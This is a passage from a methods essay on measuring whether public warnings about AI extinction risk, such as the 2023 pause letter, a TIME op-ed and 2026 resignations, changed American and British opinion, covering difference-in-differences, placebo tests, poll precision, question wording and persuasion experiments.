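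The evaluator has to assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else disturbed it. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that in March 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, or about a point a month. Reuters/Ipsos asked a different question, but if its figure was rising at a similar rate, about 1 point of its 3-point rise between August and September would have happened without any September event.

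It is hard to be sure that nothing else disturbed the trend. A trend fitted to polls from before GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 doesn't include the model's effect on opinion, so the gap between that trend and polls taken after the pause letter combines the effects of GPT-4 and the letter. An evaluator who starts her trend after the release has only 15 days before newspapers reported the letter, which is too short to show how opinion was changing as people got used to the new model. The intervals in September 2026 are even shorter, with five days between the start of Astra's release and Coxon's resignation, and four between Coxon and Amodei.

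If a long survey is under way when an event happens, an evaluator can instead compare people interviewed just before the event with those interviewed just after it. Muñoz and colleagues tested this on the attack at the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris on 7 January 2015, using a French survey that ran from October to March. Leaving out interviews from the day of the attack, they found that satisfaction with the government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.88 points higher among people interviewed afterwards. But those people were also younger, better educated and harder to reach, because interviewers get to retired people first. When they kept only the 20 days on either side and adjusted for such differences, the estimate was 1.07 points. The narrower window cut the sample from 1,867 people to about 300.

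The researchers had some advantages over someone evaluating an op-ed. The attack surprised almost everyone and dominated the French news for more than two weeks, so a smaller event was unlikely to explain the change. Even so, they measured the combined effect of the attack and the speeches and mass demonstrations that followed it. The TIME op-ed never dominated the news that way, and many respondents would not have heard of it.

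### Trying the method on false dates

An evaluator can check her method with a *placebo test*, which applies the method to a date on which nothing happened. If an "effect" appears there too, she has reason to distrust the real result. Muñoz and colleagues recommend taking only the people interviewed before the event, splitting them in half by interview date, and comparing the halves. Only 6 of the 44 published studies they reviewed used placebo dates.

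*Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. A standard test should find an effect that isn't there about 5% of the time, but these tests did so more than twice as often. The main reasons were that different kinds of people answered at different stages of a survey and that opinion was already drifting. A statistically significant jump in opinion after an open letter is therefore weaker evidence than the usual calculation suggests.

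Testing false dates shows how much an outcome moves in ordinary weeks. If support for a pause often shifts by 3 points between fortnights with no notable event, a 3-point rise after a letter is weak evidence that the letter had an effect. But passing the test does not rule out the effect of a simultaneous event. If opinion had been steady until 28 March 2023 and then jumped, the evaluator still would not know whether the letter or the op-ed caused the jump. The test also needs some ordinary weeks, and while there were a few between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it would be hard to find any between the break-in at Hugging Face and the midterms.

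### Comparing with people who were less exposed

Projecting a trend fails when something else happens at the same time as the episode. Evaluators usually respond by finding a group that experienced the other event but not the episode. In *difference-in-differences*, they measure the change in each group and subtract one from the other. Suppose that, over the weeks around an open letter, support for a pause rises from 34% to 46% in the United States and from 30% to 37% in a country where nobody heard of the letter. The changes are 12 and 7 points, so the estimated effect is 5 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised support equally in both countries, such as a new AI model.

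This subtraction works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the letter, an assumption called *parallel trends*. The letter's effect must also not have begun before the date the evaluator chose, and the letter must not have reached the comparison group. If it did reach that group, the subtraction removes part of its effect. Suppose the letter also raised support abroad by 3 points. The new model then accounts for the other 4 of the 7 points there. If the model also added 4 points in the United States, the letter raised American support by 8 points, not 5. If the letter had the same effect in both countries, the estimate would be zero, however large that effect was.

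Muñoz and colleagues warn that comparisons with other countries do not work where an event's influence crosses borders, and mention research on how a terrorist attack affected attitudes to immigrants in distant countries. English-language news about AI spreads quickly enough to cause this problem. Within days, newspapers in India and the United Arab Emirates had reported Coxon's resignation, and ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026) gave Japanese readers long extracts from his statement. Switzerland is not an unaffected comparison for spring 2023 either, because *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found that attention to AI rose sharply in the Swiss press and parliament.

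Parallel trends become doubtful if the comparison country has a more separate press, even though such a country might seem safer. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) found that the share of neutral posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, fell significantly after GPT-4's release. So opinion in China seems to have reacted to the model, although OpenAI did not offer its products there. China is a good comparison only if GPT-4 moved Chinese and American opinion by the same amount, which is unlikely when people in only one of the countries could easily use it.

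Comparing groups within one country raises the same difficulty. Software engineers probably heard more about the pause letter than retired people did, but they had also tried GPT-4 more often. Suppose engineers' support for a pause began to diverge from everyone else's a week before the letter appeared. Perhaps GPT-4 had affected them more, in which case the trends were not parallel. Or perhaps some had seen the draft, so the letter's effect started early. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) allows for both explanations at once and calculates the range of effects consistent with the data. The range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number would, but the evaluator still has to decide how much early reaction is plausible.

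*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) reviews recent extensions of the method, including ones for groups that are treated at different times. Those would suit a series of local protests or a speaking tour, because a town that has not yet had its protest can serve as a comparison for one that has. A national op-ed reaches everyone at once, so it leaves no comparison group of this kind.

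When no single comparison is close enough, an evaluator can combine several into a weighted average called a *synthetic control*. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal did this in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. They combined other Spanish regions, mostly Catalonia with some of Madrid, and chose weights that made the average resemble the Basque economy before the violence. After the violence began, Basque income per head fell about 10% below that of the synthetic control.

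For the pause letter, the evaluator would look for a weighted average of opinion on AI in other countries that had tracked American opinion for a long time before March 2023. She would need polls that asked the same question often in all of them. Pollsters had little reason to ask about a pause in AI training before somebody proposed one, so this history is missing for the outcome that matters most. She would also need enough countries to test whether the gap between American opinion and the average could be due to chance. To do this, she would repeat the calculation for each comparison country as if the letter had appeared there, and check whether the American gap is the largest. With nine comparison countries, it would be the largest by chance one time in ten, and she would need nineteen to reach the customary one in twenty. An average of countries that all heard about the letter would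 still not show what opinion would have been without it.

### Comparing people by how much they saw

People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it and to remember what they read, so comparing people who noticed a warning with people who didn't will probably give the wrong estimate of its effect. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Suppose 60% of this group and 45% of the other respondents want AI to slow down. The 15-point difference would be the effect of the news only if the same share of both groups would have wanted a slowdown without it. Muñoz and colleagues reject comparisons based on recall for this reason.

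Interviewing the same people before and after is better, because the evaluator can then see whether the followers' views changed. She still has to assume that the two groups' views would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Someone who followed the companies' calls for a slowdown had probably also read about the break-ins and Coxon, so the comparison would at best measure the effect of following AI news that September. To isolate the effect of one article, a researcher has to decide who reads it.

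### What the dates can still establish

An evaluator who cannot separate the events can sometimes estimate their combined effect. Baumann and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to about 1,500 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and to a similar number in July and August 2023. Between the surveys, the proportion who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decisions that affect people rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving such decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Every event in the first timeline happened between the two surveys. Baumann and colleagues attribute the change to the boom in generative AI that ChatGPT began, which is reasonable if the warnings are counted as part of the boom. However, two surveys are not enough to tell whether acceptance was already falling in 2021, and the questions were about uses of AI rather than extinction.

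The combined effect of several events also limits how much any one of them can have done. If the August and September Reuters/Ipsos samples were about the same size (1,277 people in September) and behaved like simple random samples, the true change was probably between a fall of about 1 point and a rise of about 7. Coxon's resignation can therefore have added at most about 7 points, provided that the figure would not otherwise have fallen. That range is wide, but it would rule out the claim that he turned a fifth of the country against AI. The number of people an event reached sets another limit. If only 5% of adults had read or heard about an article, it cannot directly have changed the minds of more than 5%, although those people might have persuaded others.

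Timing can sometimes rule out an episode as a cause. Sanders promised his bill the day after Coxon resigned, but ASCII.jp reported that he and Casar had already announced it on 3 September. Coxon may have brought the bill more attention or supporters, but he did not cause them to propose it, unless they knew what he was about to do. Some people on X suspected a coordinated campaign, but ASCII.jp found no independent evidence of one. Amodei's essay also cannot explain Senator Cruz's alarm, which came about two days earlier.

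Crediting the September warnings with the election results would also require showing what they added to voters' existing concerns and to the campaign spending. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. But a majority had already given a similar answer about their own lives in March, before any of the break-ins. NDTV Profit also reported that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, which voters had objected to since at least the spring. Campaigners for stricter AI rules had spent more than $63 million on the elections, and their opponents at least $54 million.

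Records with exact times can separate events that are too close together for polls to tell apart. If a campaign group logs the hour each new member joins, it can count those who joined between Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay. People who took a week to decide would still be counted under the wrong event.

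## What changes in the polls can show

People who argue about whether a warning worked usually cite polls, because polls measure public support more directly than anything else. A single poll describes opinion on one date. To show a change, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question at different times. Long-run, comparable data on public opinion about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, which names two YouGov surveys among the few exceptions: one on whether workers worry about automation of their jobs and one on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Pollsters started asking about extinction more recently.

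### A question about the end of the human race

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov repeated the question in November 2023, March 2025, June 2025 and spring 2026 (YouGov, 2023, 2025, 2026).

| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Main warnings since the previous poll |
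|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | (first poll, five days after the pause letter and TIME op-ed made news) |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Hinton's departure from Google, extinction statement |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | Leike's resignation |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | None |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sharma's resignation |

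The series begins too late to measure the effect of the two episodes that people argue about most, and the 46% may already include that effect. We can't tell from the series whether those episodes raised concern from, say, 40% or lowered it from 50%. YouGov also asked the same 20,810 people about the pause letter on the same day. If that question came first, respondents had just read about "profound risks to society and humanity" when they said how concerned they were.

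Concern then fell by 9 points in two years, and between April and November 2023 the share who were "not at all concerned" rose from 17% to 23%. Both changes are consistent with the public tiring of the warnings, but those seven months also gave people time to get used to chatbots. The question also measures fear of AI, which can fade while trust in the people who warn about it stays the same.

The 6-point rise in spring 2025 shows that opinion about AI can change without a famous warning, because none of the main warnings came between those two polls. On another YouGov question, the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose even more, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. That share had barely changed by April 2026, when it was 46%, even though Yudkowsky and Soares's book and Sharma's resignation had come in between.

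### How large a change has to be

Some of the changes in the table are too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose two polls each have 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, and about half of them give a particular answer. The standard error of each percentage, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Both percentages have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 2.2 points.

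By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 4.4 points. But a pair of polls would show a significant difference only half the time if the true change were exactly 4.4 points, since chance is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. The true change has to be 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points, for the polls to detect it four times out of five. Statisticians call this the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true change that a study of a given size would usually find.

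Real polls are less precise because pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, the weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, with a standard deviation of 0.809. The effect of weighting is commonly approximated by multiplying the variance by 1 plus the square of that standard deviation, or about 1.65. By that estimate, the poll of 1,099 respondents was about as precise as a simple random sample of 660, which has a margin of error of 3.8 points, the same figure YouGov published.

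| People in each of two polls | Minimum detectable effect, simple random samples | Minimum detectable effect, weighted like YouGov's |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 2,000 | 4.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 5,000 | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 20,000 | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |

Hardly anyone expects one op-ed to change the minds of 8% of a country within a few weeks. Two ordinary polls would usually miss the effect of even a very successful op-ed, so a finding of "no significant change" is poor evidence that the op-ed failed. For example, two polls of 1,000 people each would probably miss a 4-point effect, which is roughly ten million American adults.

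In YouGov's series, the 2-point rise up to April 2026 could easily be chance. The 3-point fall in 2023 is about the most that sampling error would usually produce, and the 6-point rise in 2025 is only slightly more than sampling error would usually produce. The 9-point fall between April 2023 and March 2025 is too large to dismiss as chance, as is the growth in the share of people who were not at all concerned. These calculations account only for sampling error, not for changes in who joins a pollster's panel or in what else the questionnaire contains.

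### Series that disagree

Reuters/Ipsos asked in August 2025 and again in October 2026 whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters agreed in October, roughly the same share as in the first poll. The book, the summer's break-ins and all the September 2026 warnings came between the two polls.

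These polls were large enough to usually detect a change of about 4 points, since their margins of error were about 2 points. The first covered 4,446 adults, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*, and the second 4,506, of whom 3,526 were registered voters, according to World Journal's *美國民調：多數選民認為川普政府與國會未認真看待AI風險* (2026). They did detect a change on another subject, as the share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% to 57%.

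This is the best polling evidence that the September warnings did not persuade many more Americans of the danger, but it has two gaps. Belief could have fallen during the first half of 2026 and recovered in September, and two readings would not show it. A warning can also win support without changing the answers to this question, if it prompts some of the 62% to act on a risk they already believed in.

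A second autumn poll gives a similar result. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from 55% in March. Concern had earlier risen by about a point a month between two polls. An evaluator who extended that rise would have expected about 60% by the end of September and could have concluded that the warnings reduced concern by 7 points. More probably, the rise had stopped, and the example shows how far off a projection from two polls can be.

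The closest comparison for spring 2023 comes from two US polls by the think tank Rethink Priorities. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) asked 2,444 adults on 14 April how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked another 2,407 adults the same question on 2 and 3 June, beginning three days after the extinction statement. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%.

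The researchers summarised the change as a *probability of superiority*. The chance that a randomly chosen American in June was more worried than one in April was 52%, counting ties as half. The researchers could not rule out 50%, which would mean no difference. The events of those seven weeks, including Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, thus had little combined effect on everyday worry. The June poll also found that 59% agreed with the extinction statement, but it could not show whether they would have agreed in April.

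In Britain, YouGov (2023) found a larger change. When people could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022, and 17% shortly after the extinction statement. AI was the only cause that gained in the fifteen months between the last two polls. The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten, so they seem to see AI as a more likely cause of extinction without thinking extinction itself more likely. Support for government contingency plans against AI also rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%, which could matter more to a campaigner than the rise in fear. ChatGPT was released during the same fifteen months, so we can credit the warnings with only part of either change.

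The British evidence for September 2026 is more limited. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings. Later that month, the pollster Opinium asked people directly whether the warnings had influenced them. Almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. With this kind of question, pollsters don't need an earlier poll for comparison, but people often misjudge why they changed a habit, or whether they changed it. The AI companies' records of British use that month would be a better test.

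The poll series show different trends partly because they measure different attitudes. In YouGov's American polls, concern about extinction rose in the first half of 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. In a survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Someone who wanted to show that a warning had worked, or had backfired, could probably find a series that seemed to support the claim. An evaluator should therefore choose her question before she sees the results.

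Even when polls ask the same question, their results can be hard to compare. YouGov drew its samples from all adults in 2023 but only from citizens in later polls. The extinction question came thirtieth in YouGov's published results for April 2026, after questions about deepfakes, military force and conscious machines. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had already spent several minutes thinking about what might go wrong before they reached it.

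### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If a quarter of adults are liberals, their 19-point rise would add less than 5 points to the national figure, which is probably too small a change to detect by comparing two polls of ordinary size.

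The September warnings can't have caused most of this divide, because another pollster had already found one in June. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. That share rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew interviewed the 3,488 adults in its 2026 poll between 22 and 28 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

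| More concerned than excited | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans and leaners | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and leaners | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, even though opinion within the parties changed. A warning that persuaded one party and annoyed the other could have no visible effect on the total and still change the politics of the subject. The jump from 2022 to 2023, by contrast, was almost the same size in both parties, so whatever effect ChatGPT and the first warnings had, they did not immediately divide Americans by party.

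Republicans had already lost 4 of their 10 points by August 2024. All of the Democrats' rise came later, in surveys taken after President Trump, an enthusiast for AI, returned to office. Voters often take their view of a new issue from the politicians they like or dislike, which could explain much of the Democrats' rise even if warnings about extinction had no effect.

The choice of messenger may have added to it. Engagious (2026), a consultancy, tested arguments for AI regulation on members of the public. In one round it argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Respondents supported the six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign that fails to frighten conservatives may still get their support for a law.

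Amodei feared that sensational warnings would split the public along cultural lines, and these figures show that the public has split. But conservatives' concern about extinction has barely fallen since 2023, and one would expect a larger fall if blunt speakers had discredited the idea with them. Amodei could reply that their concern would have risen without those speakers, as it did among liberals, and the polls can't show whether he would be right.

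The size of the divide also depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. A few days earlier, in the Politico poll that The Blaze described, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In a YouGov survey for CBS News on 16–18 September, views of AI did not closely follow party.

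### When wording matters more than events

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and quoted the letter's warning. It found 69% in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% against. Eleven days later, Elsey and Moss found 51% in favour and 25% against. They told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. The 18-point difference in support is twice the largest change in YouGov's extinction series over three years.

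Elsey and Moss had changed the wording to avoid demand effects, which arise when respondents guess what answer the researcher wants and give it. Mentioning a thousand experts who all want a pause is a strong hint, but it may not fully explain the difference between the polls. YouGov had also tried three other versions of the question. Support ranged from 58% to 61% across them, and was 60% in the one that included a short opposing argument. Elsey and Moss counted 20% of people as neutral, and a neutral answer may have attracted some who would otherwise have leaned towards a pause.

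Comparing polls that asked different questions shows nothing about the warnings, and the choice of polls can make support for pausing or slowing AI seem to have fallen or risen in the years since. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 48% wanted to pause AI development, far below YouGov's earlier 69%. But when Quinnipiac offered four options later that month, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. That total of 77% is far above Elsey and Moss's earlier 51%.

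Polls on extinction in the same autumn varied just as much. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The other polls were by Politico, Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos.

| Poll | Answers in the main figure | Share | Strongest answers only | Share |
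|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Significant risk or almost certain | 37% |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Very concerned | 38% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 5 October | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% | – | – |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 33% | High risk | 33% |

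The polls disagree much less if one counts only the strongest answers, which range from 33% to 38%. It seems that roughly a third of Americans were seriously alarmed, and about another third would acknowledge some risk or concern when a pollster raised it. A journalist who counted both groups in September but only the first in October would report that fear of extinction had halved.

Poll results also depend on the question's time limit and the form of the answer. YouGov's spring 2023 polling, as Elsey and Moss describe it, set no time limit and found that 44% thought AI very or somewhat likely to cause extinction. When Elsey and Moss set a limit, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten. When Rethink Priorities asked in June for a percentage chance by 2100, the average answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%. A few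 very high answers had pulled up the average, so a warning that badly frightened a small minority could raise it without changing the typical person's view.

People may also disagree about what "concerned" means. Elsey and Moss pointed out that respondents could be reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. They therefore asked about probability and worry separately, and found that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all. To check whether people were hiding their real views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive, they also asked respondents to guess what others believed. The median guess was that 13% of the population thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, slightly more than the 9% who said so themselves. The gap might mean that some people were holding back, or only that respondents overestimated others'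 fears. If people do hold back, a warning from someone as respected as Hinton could raise the number who admit to a belief in polls without changing how many hold it.

Agreeing with a statement in a poll also takes no effort or commitment. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. In it, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Few pollsters report these two figures together, but for a campaign that needs volunteers or votes, a rise from 6% to 9% in the second might be worth more than a rise of ten points in the first.

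### Interviews just before and just after

Muñoz and colleagues compared people interviewed just before the Charlie Hebdo attack with people interviewed just after it in the same French survey. Their comparison assumes that when people answer is unrelated to their opinions (*temporal ignorability*) and that nothing except the event could make the later answers differ (*excludability*). Coxon's resignation meets the second condition better than most episodes, but only between 8 September and Amodei's essay four days later.

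An ordinary academic survey collects too few interviews in four days to detect a small change in opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July, or about 39 a day. If it had run the same survey in September, it would have collected about 155 interviews in the four days between the resignation and the essay. If an evaluator compared those with 155 from the four days before, the smallest change they could reliably detect would be about 20 points, after allowing for Annenberg's weighting. To detect a 3-point change, the survey would need about 7,000 interviews in each four-day period, or about 1,800 a day.

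A pollster can make the first assumption safer by randomly dividing the sample in advance and contacting each part at a different time. An earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had a suitable structure, with 659 people answering between 17 February and 1 March and another 671 between 9 and 20 March. The comparison would have been fair if an important resignation had fallen in the week between and chance alone had decided who was in each group. Even then, it would have detected only effects of about 10 points or more.

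Interviewing the same people twice measures change more precisely than interviewing two separate samples, because most of the variation in opinion is between people and cancels out when each person's answers are compared with their own earlier ones. In the summer, Annenberg re-interviewed 1,241 of its spring respondents, or 93%. If people's answers in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.7, the minimum detectable effect is about 4 points, compared with about 7 for two fresh samples of that size. But Annenberg's rounds were several months apart, so the effect of one resignation would be mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in between. An evaluator would need to conduct the second interview within days of the event.

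Short polls with very large samples come closest to what she needs. YouGov reached 20,810 people in a single day in April 2023, and two polls of that size, on 7 and 10 September 2026, could have detected a change of less than 2 points. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked at the right time, on 10 September, whether the possibility was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". If YouGov had also asked the same question a week earlier, the results would have given a rare measurement of British opinion between Coxon and Amodei.

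Even a poll that large would measure the average effect on everyone, including people who had heard nothing. If 30% of adults knew of the resignation when they answered, and it raised concern among them by 10 points, the poll would show a rise of 3 points. Asking the later respondents whether they had heard of Coxon would not solve this, because nobody could tell which of the earlier respondents would later hear of him.

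Coxon announced his resignation without warning, so no pollster could prepare for it. The organisers of an open letter, however, know its publication date in advance. They could pay for a large poll the day before and another three days later, with the same neutral question in both.

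## What experiments with articles and talks show

An experiment can separate an article's effect from that of other news because the experimenter decides who reads the article. A poll taken after the article appears can't do this. Suppose an experimenter gives the TIME op-ed to a random half of her participants and an article about gardening to the rest. Both halves have lived through GPT-4's release, the pause letter and the same headlines. They differ only by chance and in what they were given to read, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the reading caused the difference.

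Some researchers use no comparison group and instead ask the same people the same questions before and after they read. This still removes most confounders, because other events, such as the release of a new AI model, are unlikely to occur during the few minutes the exercise takes.

Researchers in these experiments get people to read an article that most of them would never have opened. They usually ask for readers' views at once, before the readers have forgotten the article or seen a reply to it, and readers can often guess what is being studied. So an experiment can find a large effect even if the article has only a tiny one in the country as a whole.

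### The TIME op-ed and six other items

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that works to raise awareness of threats to human survival, tested Yudkowsky's op-ed soon after TIME published it. In April 2023 it recruited Americans through the survey platform Prolific and showed each group of 50 one article or video. The group's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* gives the results for 300 people who answered questions about a pause.

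The share of participants who said that AI laboratories should stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% beforehand to 39% afterwards. Support for a government moratorium, if the laboratories were too slow to act, rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a pause by the laboratories rose for most items but fell for one from Fox News.

The group also asked people how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, how concerned they were, and how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a pause. The table shows the average changes, with a dash where the group's posts give no figure.

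| Item | Estimated chance of extinction | Concern (0 to 10) | Likelihood of voting (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky's op-ed | +11 points | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | +9 points | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | +9 points | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| The Economist | +8 points | +1.5 | – |
| Fox News video | +8 points | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | +4 points | +1.3 | – |
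| Fox News article | +4 points | +0.9 | +0.1 |

Yudkowsky's op-ed did about as well with these readers as the milder items. It would probably have done worse if the passage about airstrikes had repelled most of them. But the voting question was only about whether people would turn out, so readers who became more eager to vote against a pause after reading the op-ed would also have given higher answers.

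The groups were too small to rank the items. A percentage measured on 50 people has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 10. The study could reliably detect a difference between two items only if it was about 28 points or more. The fall after the Fox News item could easily be chance. The average rise from 24% to 39% is more reliable, because it comes from 300 people and is about four times its standard error.

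The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade more. More than 80% of the people who saw the items from The Economist, CNN, CNBC and TIME expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two from Fox News. But the items also differed in content, and the Fox News video was about the White House's response to concerns. To isolate the outlet's influence, a researcher would have to show the same article under different logos. The group also doesn't say in its posts whether it assigned people to items at random, so different kinds of people may have seen different items.

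Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and after reading Yudkowsky's op-ed, 48% either added AI to their list or moved it up. This measure is especially hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group that went without an item. Someone who has just read that AI will kill everyone may list it because it is on their mind, even if they don't believe the claim.

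The same question is more informative when put to new people who have read nothing. About 7% named AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. The figure later reached 24%, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and then 34%, according to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" might explain the latest rise, according to the later post, although there were few measurements to go on.

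One reader of the group's 2023 results objected that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The political skew probably mattered less in 2023, when liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction, than it would if the study were repeated now.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same anonymous survey before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and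 89 completed both surveys and could have their answers matched.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the middle of each range to calculate averages. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

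| How much they already knew | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern fits the idea that arguments matter most to people who have not heard them before. It also fits the idea that newcomers have no firm view and are readier to go along with those around them. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most. Across the whole audience, people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident too, which Kestin and Soares took as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. However, an hour with one persuasive speaker might raise both estimates and confidence, whether or not he was right.

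The result for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates. Even if a quarter of all such experts would raise their estimates after this talk, a sample of ten would include none of them about one time in eighteen. The experts in the sample were also only self-described. Kestin and Soares called the evidence weak and suggested that experts may have responded to points Kestin raised, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to interpret human values.

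Another study also found little movement after AI experts read short texts on AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a slight shift towards more concern, but it was too weak to establish an effect. The readings included an excerpt by Stuart Russell on keeping AI aligned with human aims, which is much milder than a call for airstrikes, so the study is weak evidence about whether blunt warnings put experts off.

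Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched participants agreed with the extinction statement. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. The audience's average estimate of the risk was also about three times the average that AI researchers gave in 2023. People who choose to spend an evening hearing a warning about human extinction are not typical, and a talk that affects them could have little effect on a less interested audience.

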